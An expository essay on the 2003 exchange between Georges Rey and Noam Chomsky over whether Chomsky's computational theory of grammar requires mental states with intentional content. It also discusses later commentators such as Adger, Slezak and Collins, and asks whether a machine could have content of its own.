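# Georges Rey and Noam Chomsky on whether a computational theory of language needs intentional content

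## The 2003 exchange and the question behind it

In 2003 the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher of mind Georges Rey published an exchange over whether Chomsky's theory of language has to treat states of a speaker's brain as being about anything. From the 1950s onward, Chomsky had turned the study of grammar into a study of the human mind. Rey accepts most of what Chomsky says about grammar but objects to some of what he says about minds. They disagreed over whether a child learning English has something in her head that is about nouns in the way a thought can be about Vienna. Rey argued that the theory seems to need such states, and that Chomsky relies on them in some passages and rejects them in others. Chomsky answered that he had never relied on them outside informal talk.

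The exchange appeared in Louise Antony and Norbert Hornstein's *Chomsky and His Critics* (2003), the tenth volume of a Blackwell series in which critics write essays on a living philosopher, who then replies. Rey's essay, "Chomsky, Intentionality, and a CRTT", is on pages 105–139, and Chomsky's "Reply to Rey" is on pages 274–287.

Rey writes on page 106 that the dispute had gone on for some thirty years. He names W. V. Quine, Gilbert Harman, John Searle and Stephen Stich among the philosophers who had pressed Chomsky on related points and, he thinks, come away unsatisfied. Gabe Dupre, reviewing Rey's later book *Representation of Language*, recalls that Chomsky's kind of grammar was a central topic in the philosophy of mind and language for a couple of decades from the early 1960s, but that interest waned in the 1990s as philosophers of mind turned to neuroscience and consciousness. Rey kept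 working on the subject and published the book in 2020. His department at the University of Maryland, where he is now emeritus, set aside two days in February 2026 for a symposium on his work, according to the university's *Georges Rey* page.

### What the two agree on

Rey begins by conceding that Chomsky has established beyond reasonable doubt that ordinary grammatical ability has a subtle and intricate structure, and that this probably involves a largely innate device in the human brain (p. 105). He also grants that scientists may properly study the underlying ability, which linguists call competence, and not only the speech it produces.

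Both men treat linguistics as a branch of psychology. Alex Barber (2003), in his *Introduction* to the collection *Epistemology of Language*, describes two rivals to this view. Jerrold Katz held that languages are abstract objects, like those of mathematics, while Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny held that linguists study symbols out in the physical world. Rey has no sympathy with either position in this exchange, and he criticizes Chomsky while accepting Chomsky's general approach to linguistics.

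In their introduction to the volume, Antony and Hornstein set out the case for an innate device, which starts from how little evidence children have. A child hears a finite number of sentences but comes to command an unbounded number. What she hears includes slips of the tongue, half-sentences and slurred words. Adults do not correct her grammar systematically, and she mostly ignores them when they try. She probably absorbs only the simple sentences, although much of what she comes to know concerns complex ones. Chomsky concludes that she starts with a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages, with some settings that experience fixes differently in Boston and in Moscow.

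A pair of sentences from Barber shows the kind of fact linguists explain with a grammar. English speakers accept "The fact that he has resigned won't change anything". They reject "The fact that he hasn't resigned will change anything", unless they stress the last word so that it means "anything you care to mention". In both sentences a negative comes before "anything", so neither the presence of a negative nor the word order explains the difference.

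The theory that Barber reports explains it by the way the words group into phrases, and the phrases into larger phrases. One item "c-commands" another when neither contains the other and the phrase immediately above the first also contains the second. "Anything", in its ordinary use, needs a negative or some similar item to c-command it. "Won't" belongs to the main clause, and the phrase immediately above it contains "change anything", so the first sentence is acceptable. "Hasn't" is inside the subject, "the fact that he hasn't resigned", and the phrase immediately above it ends before "anything", so it does not c-command "anything". Hardly any English speakers have heard of c-command, yet speakers' judgements match the rule. Rey and Chomsky disagree about how to describe the relation between the speaker and the rule.

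Chomsky calls the thing that has this structure an I-language (the "I" is for "internal"). It is the state that one person's language faculty, the part of the mind or brain dedicated to language, has reached. It contrasts with English or French, conceived as public objects that many people share. On page 275 of his reply, he describes an I-language as a computational system that generates expressions. Each expression E has two sides, PHON(E), which the systems for sound and movement use, and SEM(E), which the systems for thought use. For "Mary left", PHON(E) is roughly what a speaker's mouth and ears work with, and SEM(E) is what the rest of her mind works with when she uses the sentence to talk about Mary.

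Speakers understand "which book" in "Which book did Mary read?" as the object of "read", even though it comes at the start of the sentence. In several versions of his theory, Chomsky therefore puts an unpronounced element, called a trace, after "read" to mark where the phrase moved from. Traces come up repeatedly in the argument with Rey because a mental state about a trace would be about something nobody could hear.

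### Computation, representation and content

A computation, as the term is used here, is a process that turns some symbols into others by rules that mention only their form. Suppose a machine has a rule for writing down Q whenever it holds one string of the form "if P then Q" and another that is just P. The machine can apply this rule without understanding what P and Q mean. But if the first two strings are true, Q must be true as well, whatever the strings are about, so the machine can carry out a valid inference mechanically, using only the shapes of the symbols.

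The strings count as representations only if they stand for something. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and a representation's intentional content is what it is about. The word "intentionality" has nothing special to do with doing things on purpose, and Rey calls it very unfortunate in *An Interview With Georges Rey*, in the journal *Filosofisk supplement*.

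A representation can have content even when the thing it is about does not exist. In a note on page 128 of his chapter, Rey distinguishes two uses of "representation". Calling something a representation of Mozart's nephew usually suggests that Mozart had a nephew, but there can be an image of a rotating cube without any cube. Rey says that he will use the word only in the second way. So when he credits a speaker with representations of nouns or traces, he has not yet said that there are any nouns or traces for them to match.

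The Computational Representational Theory of Thought (CRTT), which Rey names in his title, is the theory that thinking consists of computations over representations that occur in the brain.

### Why Rey wants the theory

Rey's main reason for CRTT is that people and many animals behave in ways that seem explicable only if they perceive, remember, reason and plan. This reason has little to do with language. On page 109 he says that such creatures often pass from one state to the next rationally, and that they often do so because of what the states are about. For example, someone who believes that the shop shuts at five, and that it is now six, comes to believe that the shop has shut. The content of the first two beliefs makes the third sensible to form.

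Many people long thought that no physical account could cover this. Descartes held that the rational soul could not come from matter, and Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who revived the medieval notion of intentionality, held that intentionality could not be understood in physical terms. CRTT offers an answer to Descartes, at least. Rey's example, on page 110, is a person at the edge of a drop. Light strikes her retina, a physical event that causes a representation in her brain with the content that there is an abyss underfoot. That representation then causes a rush of adrenalin, which is also physical. If she has further representations, including one of a wish not to fall, a similar chain could end in a step backwards. Every link in the chain is an ordinary cause, and because computations can follow the logical form of the symbols they work on, the chain can also be a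 piece of reasoning.

The same framework covers people who reason badly. A gambler who thinks that a run of losses makes a win more likely is mistaken, but we still explain his actions by his beliefs. Rey also points to work on perceptual illusions, where psychologists suppose that the visual system draws inferences about three-dimensional surfaces. He cites work on choice as well, where people take contradictory attitudes to the same decision because they represent it sometimes as a gain and sometimes as a loss. Rey notes on page 113 that CRTT could be true of a system that felt nothing and had no conscious access to its own workings, which is one reason it looks so well suited to grammar.

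Rey describes CRTT modestly, as "not so much a theory as a research program" (p. 110). He repeats the psychologist Dan Osherson's comparison with Robert Boyle, who had no clear idea of what atoms were like when he proposed that they make up chemical substances. Researchers do not know whether the brain's medium of representation resembles sentences or images, whether the computations run one at a time or in parallel, or how far separate systems in the mind can draw on one another's information. Rey does not expect anyone to find the detailed principles in our grandchildren's lifetimes, if ever, but he claims that nobody has another serious framework in which to ask the questions.

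Rey is also open about a larger gap. Researchers have made much more progress on computation than on representation. They can specify the steps of a program without saying what its symbols are about, and Rey says on page 111 that they mostly take the contents for granted. So CRTT may explain how a state with a certain content can cause things in a rational order, but it does not by itself explain how the state came to have that content. This weakens any attempt to hold Chomsky to the theory as if it were settled science. Rey's case has to rest on how Chomsky describes his own work and on the lack of a good alternative.

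Chomsky is more sceptical than Rey about what computation has achieved. He says on page 280 of his reply that he does not think Turing's theory of computability, the mathematical basis of CRTT, bears on the mind–body problem at all. On page 275 he quotes the psychologist C. R. Gallistel as saying that we do not understand how the nervous system computes, even in simple arithmetic. But Chomsky says on the same page that an I-language is a computational system. He and Rey can therefore largely agree on the "computational" part of CRTT, but they disagree about the "representational" part.

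### The dispute, and a difficulty in reading it

Rey thinks that Chomsky's theory, as Chomsky usually presents it, is committed to intentional content, because Chomsky describes it in terms of representing, information, and knowing or "cognizing" rules. Rey also finds passages in which Chomsky denies that such notions have any place in science, and he concludes that Chomsky seems to want "to have intentionality and a CRTT and to deny them too" (p. 107). Chomsky replies that these words belong to the informal presentation of problems and do not appear in the theory itself. He writes of the difficulties Rey raises about content, "I do not face these problems because I do not use these notions" (p. 279).

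Rey says on page 107 that he is no linguist and is concerned only with Chomsky's "metalinguistics", the claims about representation and psychological reality that Chomsky adds to his proposals about grammar. He does not mean any of this as a criticism of Chomsky's linguistics. Rey himself raises the fair question of whether the added claims make any difference to the proposals.

In parts of his reply, Chomsky answers material that is not in Rey's chapter as printed. Much of the reply plainly does address the printed chapter. On page 279 Chomsky quotes Rey's definition of intentionality from page 106, and on page 285 he discusses a sentence about cats, dogs and c-command from page 117. But on pages 277 and 278 he refers to a "section 5.1" on the alleged need for intentional content, while Rey's printed section 5 has four parts, numbered (i) to (iv), on ways Chomsky might do without intentionality.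 On the same pages he borrows Rey's phrase "clutter up the notation", quotes him on "the phenomena in the oral cavity", and discusses as Rey's example the feature [+voice], which distinguishes the sound of "b" from that of "p". None of these is in the printed chapter.

Their origin is unconfirmed. Rey published a companion paper the same year, "Intentional Content and a Chomskian Linguistics", in the collection Barber edited. He and Chomsky also exchanged about a hundred pages of email, by Rey's estimate in Filosofisk supplement. Chomsky may have been answering the companion paper, or an earlier draft of the chapter. Barber summarises the companion paper as an attempt to reconcile linguists' use of words like "representation" with Chomsky's hostility to intentional notions, and he does not mention voicing or the mouth in that summary.

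Rey does hold this line of thought. In the interview he complains that Chomsky treats voicing as both something in the brain and a feature of a sound, when it cannot be both, and he proposes that the brain instead contains a representation of voicing. Pages 277 and 278 are easier to understand with that complaint in mind. But readers cannot tell from the printed chapter whether Chomsky quotes Rey fairly there, and the two dispute each other's fairness. Chomsky finds "pervasive misunderstanding" in Rey's account of his views (page 279), while Rey remembers the emails as "by and large fruitless" and says that Chomsky stonewalled.

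## Is a grammar represented in the mind or only realised in the brain?

In *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky compared two missiles. One obeys the laws that govern the moon's orbit, as any object in free flight does, while the other carries a representation of those laws and uses it to compute its path. Both might follow the same curve, so an observer could not tell them apart from their flights alone. Chomsky took the second missile as his model for a speaker's grasp of her language. In *Chomsky, Intentionality, and a CRTT*, Rey asks what makes a speaker like the second missile rather than the first (p. 108).

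He thinks the brain might realise a grammar without representing it, much as digestion satisfies the laws of chemistry though presumably nothing in the stomach represents those laws (p. 106). Linguists draw a sentence as a branching tree, in which a phrase such as "on the table" hangs from a point called a node. Some structure in the brain could have that shape, and its node for "on the table" might not be about anything, just as a node in a molecule isn't (pp. 108–109).

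Someone who held this view could accept that a grammar describes an internal system going far beyond anything observable in speech. She would deny only that the system's states are about nouns, phrases or rules. She would therefore not be a behaviourist, although Rey suspects that Chomsky sometimes sees behaviourism as the only alternative to his own position (p. 129).

Rey calls something psychologically real if it is "either represented or defined over representations" (p. 108). A rule can therefore be psychologically real without itself being represented. For example, a pocket calculator can add without containing a statement of the rules of addition. Its circuits work on states that stand for numbers, so the rules are defined over representations. Similarly, the c-command rule would meet Rey's condition if it operated on states of a speaker's brain that stand for words and phrases, even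 if the brain contained no statement of the rule.

### Longitude

Chomsky had answered earlier doubts of this kind by asking, "What is 'psychological reality', as distinct from 'truth', in a certain domain?", and he saw no difference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied in 1980 with an example from geography. True statements locate mountains and rivers by latitude and longitude, but the equator does not have the kind of physical reality that the Mississippi has. A theory can therefore be true even though some of its terms reflect only how we chose to write it down.

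Chomsky conceded the same year that he had made an error, and that there is "a question of physical (or psychological) reality apart from truth". But he then discussed only versions of his theory that yield the same results. Rey thinks this missed the larger issue of why anyone should take the talk of representation in any version as more than a feature of the notation (p. 109).

Rey found a passage from 1988 in which Chomsky himself asks whether a theory that works also describes something the mind represents (p. 129). The passage is about theories of meaning that use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Chomsky said that someone who believes such a theory can take it to be about how the mind represents these matters, or as just a kind of mathematics. He thought the psychological reading had serious problems, because it is unclear how people could have access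 to calculations with possible worlds. He does not discuss the passage in his reply.

### Chomsky's answer

In 2003 Chomsky still holds that psychological reality differs from chemical or optical reality only in subject matter (p. 283). If a theory of the language faculty is true, the rules and categories it posits are real. He limits this to "substantive" conclusions, and says that Rey has missed the point of that word. Mapmakers could run the zero meridian through Paris instead of Greenwich without changing where the rivers are. Chomsky adds that latitude is somewhat different, presumably because the earth's rotation fixes the equator. But the equator was Harman's example of something less real than a river, so Chomsky's answer fits longitude better than it fits Harman's example.

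Linguists cannot choose freely between rival grammars, because rival grammars predict different facts. If a linguist proposes a principle about how expressions such as "each other" refer back to earlier phrases, she can test it on other constructions and in other languages. She can also check how well it fits what is known about language learning, language disorders and perception. Chomsky thinks she has ordinary reasons for attributing the principle to the mind or brain. He remarks that it is not located in the foot, and that general properties such as mass do not explain the facts about language.

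Nineteenth-century chemists reasoned the same way when they attributed structures to benzene and sulphuric acid. Some prominent scientists regarded those structures as mere devices for calculating reactions until well into the twentieth century, and Chomsky thinks critics of linguistics should learn from their mistake. He also points to insects, which find their way by keeping a running total of their movements and calculating where the sun should be at that time of day and year. Researchers attribute these computations to the insect's nervous system although they do not know which events in it carry them out. Chomsky calls it "methodological dualism" to accept such reasoning about chemicals and insects but demand more when the subject is human beings.

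The charge of methodological dualism seems misplaced against Rey, because he asks the same question about insects. In *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’* (2007), the philosopher Peter Slezak, who defends Chomsky, quotes Rey's remarks about ants from Rey's companion paper of 2003. An ant's navigation follows vector algebra, the arithmetic of distances and directions. Rey thinks this algebra is at best "merely implemented" in the ant's nervous system, not represented by the ant. In his interview with Filosofisk supplement, Rey makes the same charge against Chomsky. He wants scientists to study the mind as they study the rest of nature, and he calls Chomsky "a methodological dualist at the end of the day" for keeping intentionality out of that study, much as Quine and Donald Davidson did.

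In a separate reply, Chomsky compares linguistics to the physiology of digestion (p. 284). Physiologists are not content to say that digestion satisfies the laws of chemistry, since that would not even distinguish it from metabolism. They want to know what structure inside the body makes the particular laws of digestion hold. Linguists, he says, want the same kind of knowledge about the language faculty.

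This is a good answer to the suggestion that grammar is like longitude. It shows that linguists can have evidence for structure inside the speaker, and that their choice between grammars is more than a choice of notation. But it does not show that speakers represent their grammars in Rey's sense. A physiologist who discovers how the stomach works has found something real but has no reason to add that the stomach represents it. The same goes for a chemist who discovers the structure of benzene. Rey had already said that someone could be a thorough realist about grammar and still deny that the brain represents it, and Chomsky's examples fit that position well.

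### Three uses of "represent"

Chomsky would not regard this as a failure, because he does not claim that grammars are represented in Rey's sense. On pages 276 and 277, he distinguishes three informal uses of the word.

Scientists often call a structure inside an organism an "internal representation". Chomsky's example is an experiment in which researchers connect an animal's optic nerve to its auditory pathway early in life. The auditory cortex then develops a "representation" normally found in the visual cortex, and the animal uses it to see. This representation is a brain structure that has complicated relations to the things the animal sees but does not depict them. Chomsky says the language faculty contains internal representations in roughly this sense. He also expects the elements of grammar to correspond to something physiological, though not piece by piece.

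A photograph of a landscape represents it in another way, by picturing something outside itself. Chomsky allows that a technical version of this relation may suit animals, whose brain processes may match features of the environment one to one, but he does not think human language works like this. Insects are his best example of creatures to which scientists attribute representations, but they therefore support his view less than he may want. If their representations match features of the world, they differ from what he thinks a grammar provides.

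A linguist may say that elements of an I-language represent sounds and things. Chomsky treats this use of "represent" as a label for open problems. Nobody yet fully understands how a speaker gets from PHON(E) to movements of her mouth, or from SEM(E) to talk about a book she has read, and the word does not explain either.

When Rey asks whether a speaker's I-language is "really represented", Chomsky can therefore answer yes, meaning that it is an internal structure (p. 285). But the list omits Rey's use of the word. Rey's representations can have content even when nothing corresponds to it, whereas a photograph of a landscape requires a landscape. Chomsky's objections to the picture model therefore do not settle whether grammar involves representations of Rey's kind. Chomsky would reply that Rey has not explained what "content" means, which is a fair objection, since Rey admits that nobody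 has a satisfactory theory of it.

Slezak goes further and says that a system represents whatever it embodies. On his reading, the computing missile does have states that refer to planets, but this is irrelevant to what interested Chomsky, just as the colour of billiard balls is irrelevant to a Newtonian explanation of how they move. Rey found such accounts of representation baffling, and wrote in the companion paper, "I myself am unacquainted with these senses of 'represent'".

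On Slezak's reading, the missiles still differ, because one contains a mechanism that computes its path and the other does not. But if embodying a structure is enough to represent it, a stomach represents the principles of digestion, which nobody wants to say. Slezak can avoid this by limiting his claim to systems that compute. He and Rey would then disagree about whether a system can compute without having states that are about something. "Represented" and "realised" are easy to confuse even in neutral writing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Chomsky's view, for example, a language is realised in a person if it is "represented" in her language faculty.

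### "Cognize"

Philosophers had also objected to the claim that children know the principles of grammar, since children cannot state them and would not recognise them. Chomsky responded in 1980 by inventing the verb "cognize", which applies to everything we know. English speakers know that "the candidates wanted each other to win" means that each wanted the other to win. They also know that "the candidates wanted me to vote for each other" is not a well-formed way of saying that each wanted me to vote for the other. They therefore cognize both facts, and Chomsky added that they also cognize the rules from which the facts follow and the innate principles behind those rules.

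Rey thinks that "cognize" is "patently just another word for *know* – just less constrained" (p. 114). If the term extends from particular facts to rules that speakers have never heard of, he sees nothing to stop it from also extending to the laws of gravitation or the principles of metabolism.

Chomsky argued that cognizing is a kind of tacit knowledge, because if a speaker miraculously became conscious of her grammar, we would not hesitate to say that she knew it. Rey applies the same reasoning to digestion (p. 131). A person who miraculously became conscious of the principles of digestion would then know them, but it would not follow that she had known or cognized them before. Rey thinks Chomsky could have given the usual answer within CRTT, that the representations of a grammar cause things to happen in the speaker, but he has not found Chomsky willing to defend it.

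Chomsky says that he never meant "cognize" as a theoretical term (pp. 281–282). He called it "technical" only because he had invented it. He wanted to avoid the English phrase "know a language", which misleadingly suggests that a speaker stands in some relation to English as a thing outside her. In the theory itself, "Jones cognizes L" becomes "L is the state of Jones's language faculty".

Chomsky does not take the question about gravitation very seriously. He imagines a Martian scientist who watches Jones and a rock fall. If either seemed to consult Newton's laws while falling, the Martian would attribute to it an internal system containing those laws. But nothing suggests that either does, since having mass is enough to explain the fall. Mass does not explain how benzene differs from sulphuric acid, how insects navigate, or how Jones interprets sentences. The Martian would therefore say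 that benzene has a certain chemical constitution, that the insect cognizes a system of navigation, and that Jones cognizes L.

This explains why Jones does not cognize gravitation, but not why he cognizes his grammar while benzene merely has its constitution. Chomsky uses one verb for the chemical and another for the insect without giving a reason. Once he restates "cognize" in terms of the state of a faculty, Jones has his grammar much as benzene has its structure.

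### Adger's defence of structures

In *What are Linguistic Representations?* (2021; in *Mind and Language*, 2022), the linguist David Adger accepts something close to this result and thinks it is what linguists have meant all along. In ordinary English, a representation is a representation of something. Adger says that linguists in Chomsky's tradition usually use the word as they use "structure", to describe one thing rather than a relation between two. For them, a syntactic representation is a syntactic structure, and it is not about anything.

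Adger traces this use to *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory*, which Chomsky wrote in 1955. American linguists of the time, following Leonard Bloomfield, cut recorded speech into segments, classified the segments and built larger units from them. Their symbols stood for properties of the speech. Chomsky kept their phrase "level of representation" but reversed the procedure. He defined each level separately, as a set of symbols with rules for combining them, and then stated how one level maps onto another. For example, "pill" and "spill" share a single "p" at one level, which maps onto two different sounds at the next, one with a puff of air and one without. Nobody could have extracted syntactic structures from the physical properties of speech. Adger says that these structures are no more about an utterance than two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are about water.

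Chomsky's account of the 1955 work differs slightly from Adger's. He says in his reply that the work contained both relations among internal objects and a relation between PHON(E) and events outside the speaker, and that he informally called both "represent" (p. 277). But he discussed the internal relations at length and only mentioned the external one, which supports Adger's account of where the emphasis lay. Adger acknowledges that Rey's 2020 book quotes many passages from Chomsky that seem to conflict with his reading. He thinks they all fit it, but he does not go through them.

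Adger uses the question "Which woman did you wonder when left?" to show that the one-place use is enough. "Which woman" would have to occupy two positions in the structure, one at the front and one as the subject of "left". The grammar does not allow a link between them to cross the lower clause's boundary in this way, so it generates no acceptable structure and English speakers reject the sentence. This explanation refers to phrases and clauses as parts of a structure in the speaker, and it does not need anything in her that is about them.

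Rey had attacked this way of thinking in his 2020 book. In a passage that Adger quotes, he calls it invalid to infer that phonemes and noun phrases are in the brain because they are in the mind and the mind is the brain. Ghosts, angels and the fountain of youth are also "in the mind", in the sense that people have thoughts about them, but Rey says it would be "lunacy" to conclude that they are in the brain.

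Adger replies that he meant noun phrases are parts of the mind, not things the mind thinks about, and that if the mind is the brain, its parts are parts of the brain. This answers the charge of bad logic, because the inference works for components, though it fails for objects of thought. The remaining question is which of these noun phrases are. Rey takes them to be objects of thought because speakers seem to hear words and phrases in the noises around them, and explaining why speakers reject a sentence does not settle whether he is right.

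Adger also cites an experiment by Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues (2013), who played premature babies syllables beginning with "b" and "g", which differ very little acoustically, and male and female voices, which differ a great deal. Language areas of the brain responded strongly to the change of consonant but not to the change of voice. Adger infers that consonant features correspond to distinct brain states, at least partly by innate design. The experiment supports this, but Rey could agree and say that those states represent the features. Adger admits that much less is known about the features of syntax.

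On the one-place view, the structures of grammar are not about anything. Rey thinks a drawback of this view is that it makes the language faculty no more part of the mind than the immune system is, although the mind could still use it (p. 126). The judgements linguists rely on might then come from running this non-mental system and seeing what it produces, much as a person might find out which foods are indigestible by trying to digest them. Chomsky replies that he has "no idea what it takes to be 'genuinely part of the mind'" (p. 287).

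## What gives a mental state its content, and could a machine have it?

Unlike Chomsky, Rey has a test for whether something is part of a mind. He says that, to a first approximation, a state is mental if one can ask what it is about (p. 113). The test is only as clear as the notion of content, which Rey admits is puzzling even before anyone tries to reconcile it with physics. He asks what else two things must have in common if both represent Vienna, Santa Claus, the number 2 or a noun phrase (p. 112). They might share a molecular structure, an internal organisation, a disposition to behave or a causal link to their surroundings. He thinks the main problem is that nobody knows which of these would be relevant.

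Chomsky never defined "representation", but Rey finds hints of two definitions in his writings (p. 115). Some passages suggest an externalist account, on which content depends partly on things outside the brain, while others suggest an internalist account, on which it depends only on what is inside.

### What a state varies with

On the externalist account, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, or would vary with in suitable conditions. A cell in the eye that fires when light strikes it would represent light, even if it sometimes fires at random. Rey finds this account somewhat attractive. People respond to things that cannot act directly on their senses, such as the past presence of dinosaurs or the authenticity of a Rembrandt. He thinks they can respond to such things only by forming and testing hypotheses, and that telling nouns from verbs also requires hypotheses (p. 116).

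Rey then raises four objections. One, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that if light always brings a certain form of heat with it, cells that indicate light also indicate the heat, but presumably they represent only the light. The account also gets harder to apply further from the senses, since it is doubtful that people's thoughts about quarks vary with quarks, or their thoughts about gods with gods. Nor does Rey see how to treat unfamiliar environments, where a state that varies with thin cracks here might vary with thin shadows, and a state that varies with noun phrases here might vary with the sectors of some odd society.

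Rey's remaining objection applies to Chomsky in particular, because Chomsky has often denied that anything objective in the outside world corresponds to the elements of an I-language. If he is right, those elements have nothing to vary with. The hardest case is a trace, such as the one after "read" in "Which book did Mary read?" The trace makes no sound, and Rey asks what a marker for it could vary with: "An absence?" But silence also follows many words that have no trace after them, so silence alone can't identify a trace.

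Chomsky replies that this treats a representation like a photograph (p. 278). He has denied only that anyone has explained what it would mean for expressions to match mind-independent things one to one. Linguists can still study how people use expressions to make sounds and to talk about the world. This reply protects Chomsky, who never said that a trace varies with anything, but it does not help anyone who hopes to explain the content of grammatical states by what they vary with.

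An account of content also has to allow for mistakes. Rey mentions a frog that snaps at an airgun pellet (p. 111). If the frog's state varies with both flies and pellets, perhaps it represents flies-or-pellets, and the frog has made no mistake. Chomsky wrote in 2000 that misperception raises no difficulty for him, because whether the frog misperceives depends on how observers choose to describe it. Rey answers that a theorist who says the state carries information about flies has already committed herself to a view about when the frog is wrong (p. 132).

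In the same book Chomsky discussed experiments in which very brief images make a person see a rotating cube when no cube is there. He thought there was no meaningful question about the content of the person's internal representation. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, a dissertation Rey supervised, replies that content need not depend on what actually caused the state. Theories of vision group the state produced by the images with the state produced by a real cube, and separate both from the states produced by spheres. Knoll suggests that the grouped states may have in common that they are about cubes. He allows that Chomsky could instead try to group them by patterns of receptor stimulation, but thinks this would work only for some processes.

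### What a state does among other states

On the internalist account, as Rey develops it, a state's content comes from its role, which is how it interacts with other states, the senses and behaviour. His best example is "and" (p. 118), whose meaning can be explained without referring to anything outside the head. If a brain has a state R for the belief that it is raining, a state C for the belief that it is cold, and a compound state that joins R and C by some symbol, then the symbol means "and" if the compound causes both R and C, and R and C together cause the compound. A symbol for "or" would behave differently, because R alone could cause the compound but the compound would not cause R.

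Rey says that philosophers dispute even the case of "and", though he thinks "I", "now" and "looks red" may work in the same way. These expressions play nearly the same role in everyone's thinking, while the roles of "gold", "love" and "war" differ from person to person. If the categories of grammar resembled "and", a child would represent noun phrases as long as some symbol in her brain played the role that noun phrases have in the grammar. This account would suit traces well, since they also have a role in the grammar.

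Anyone who explains a symbol's content by its role must say which parts of that role count. A zoologist and a small child both think about cats, but they draw different conclusions when they hear that something is a cat. If every connection counts, they do not share the concept. To avoid that result, the theorist needs a principled way to pick out the connections that count. Quine doubted that anyone could separate the connections that make up a word's meaning from those that merely reflect people's beliefs.

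Rey thinks grammar faces this challenge too (pp. 118–119). Linguists connect grammatical categories with notions such as agent, goal and location. The psychologist Steven Pinker listed forty-one notions that children may use to learn a language, including cause, number and animacy, and added "and many others". If all of these helped to define "noun", two people with different ideas about what is animate could not share the category of noun.

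Even if someone answered Quine, another difficulty would remain, because a formal system does not, in general, fix its own interpretation. Two computers could be in the same physical and computational states while one represents a war and the other a game of chess (p. 117). The same change might stand for the loss of a battalion in one and the loss of a bishop in the other, provided that everything else fits. Rey says the same about grammar. The whole apparatus that Chomsky attributes to the brain could be taken to represent a set of mathematical structures with no nouns or verbs in it. "And" may escape this difficulty, because a symbol with the role of "and" would mean "and" in both computers. Rey finds it far from obvious that "noun" would escape too.

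Rey suspects that a satisfactory theory will combine internal and external factors, but in 2003 he called the existing proposals vague (p. 133). He offered his own in his 2020 book. As Dupre explains it, a symbol's content depends on the use that explains its other uses. For example, people can call a short, aggressive man "a Napoleon" because the name refers to Bonaparte, but that use does not explain why the name refers to Bonaparte. On this theory, some symbols can get their content from their internal role, as "and" does, and Dupre thinks the terms of grammar might be among them. He objects that the explanation would then come entirely from the computations, and that nothing would follow from also calling them representations.

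John Collins (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the same book and shares Chomsky's view of content, does not see how Rey's explanation extends to parts of a sentence that have no sound, such as traces. The explanation starts from speech sounds, which a listener registers and links to words. Rey could define both silent and pronounced parts by their place in the whole theory. But syntax has the same properties in sign languages as in spoken ones, so Collins thinks it would be a mistake to tie syntax to speech sounds. Traces are therefore still a hard case for Rey's later theory.

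### Chomsky's reply and the torn book

Chomsky does not choose between the two accounts. He responds to Quine's problem by saying, "There is no challenge until the term 'contents' is explained" (p. 286). His example is the sentence "I tore the book to shreds after memorizing and reciting it". A person tears up paper and memorises a text, but the sentence mentions only one book. Chomsky asks what sort of thing this book is, if it is part of the sentence's content. He doubts that even common sense takes the world to contain objects that are both abstract and concrete (p. 290).

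Jacob (2010), in *The scope and limits of Chomsky's naturalism*, discusses similar sentences from Chomsky's other work, such as "The bank burned down and then it moved across the street", where the building burned and the institution moved. Chomsky concludes from such cases that people, not words, refer to things. People use words to do so, and they can shift what they refer to in the middle of a sentence without confusing anyone. Because people freely choose to refer, he regards reference as a mystery that science cannot yet explain. Jacob points out that this argument does not apply directly to thoughts, since someone who hears a bark and thinks of a dog has not chosen to refer to a dog.

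The torn book is a good example against the view that each noun stands for a definite object in the world, but Rey does not hold that view. By "content" he means only whatever "X" contributes to the description "representation of X", and he deliberately leaves open what that is (p. 128). He later told Filosofisk supplement that Chomsky had mistaken externalism for the last word on intentionality and so thrown out "the baby with the bathwater". Rey says he is about 95 per cent in agreement with Chomsky's internalism.

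But Chomsky's complaint that nobody has explained content does not depend on externalism, and Rey's neutrality does not answer it. Chomsky expects Rey to define the term, but Rey thinks Chomsky should, because Chomsky's own books are full of words like "information" and "represent".

### What each man learns from Newton

Rey considers the objection that Chomsky may take representation for granted, as Newton did gravity (p. 119). He answers that Newton had impressive laws relating gravity to mass and motion, whereas nobody has comparable laws of representation. Talk of representation might turn out to be more like Newton's talk of absolute space, which physicists once thought they needed and later did better without. In a note, Rey pictures Newton putting "angel beloved" before every term in his physics to please the Church (p. 133). The phrase would add nothing to the physics, and Rey worries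 that "representation of" adds nothing to Chomsky's linguistics.

Chomsky agrees that he has no laws of representation but says he needs none, because his theory does not contain the notion (p. 277). He admires Newton for complaining that the Aristotelians merely named things they did not understand, and so "put a stop to the Improvement of natural Philosophy" (pp. 286–287). Chomsky thinks "intentional content" is a name of this sort. He would rather build a theory of what he can explain and put off the rest.

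Rey's demand for laws is also awkward for Rey, since he has none to offer. He can say that people predict one another's behaviour with impressive success by considering what others believe and want (p. 112). Chomsky, in his reply to Frances Egan in the same volume, denies that this amounts to science (p. 274). He seems right about everyday cases, since nobody needed an experiment to discover that a person who expects rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. His denial is less convincing for the research on gains and losses that Rey cites, because psychologists needed experiments to establish those results. Chomsky says he has never objected to that research (p. 280), but he does not explain how to describe its results without mentioning how people represent their options.

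### Could a machine have content of its own?

In 1993 Chomsky wrote that whether an object is a key, a table or a computer depends on what its designer intended and how people use and interpret it. He said the same about whether a device is following a rule or malfunctioning. According to Chomsky, no such questions arise about molecules, worms or the language faculty, which scientists study as they are. The passage startled Rey, because Chomsky had earlier compared a grammar in the mind to a program in a computer (pp. 120–121).

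Rey concedes that people can assign any meaning they like to the states of most existing computers. But a machine might also have a natural semantics, which would depend on its computational organisation and its relation to the outside world. He imagines Martians who use human beings as computers to calculate Martian bank balances. A brain state might still represent the edge of a table to the person, even if the Martians read it as a sum of money.

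Some philosophers think an artefact can only borrow its content from people. Daniel Dennett says this about a robot designed to serve human purposes, though he thinks human minds have no original content either. Knoll answers that being made for a purpose does not rule out having content of one's own. If some physical states have such content, an engineer could give a machine states of that kind. This makes content in a machine possible, but does not show how to recognise it. Rey's example of the war and the chess game shows that one would usually have to examine the machine's relation to the world as well as its program, which brings back his objections to externalism.

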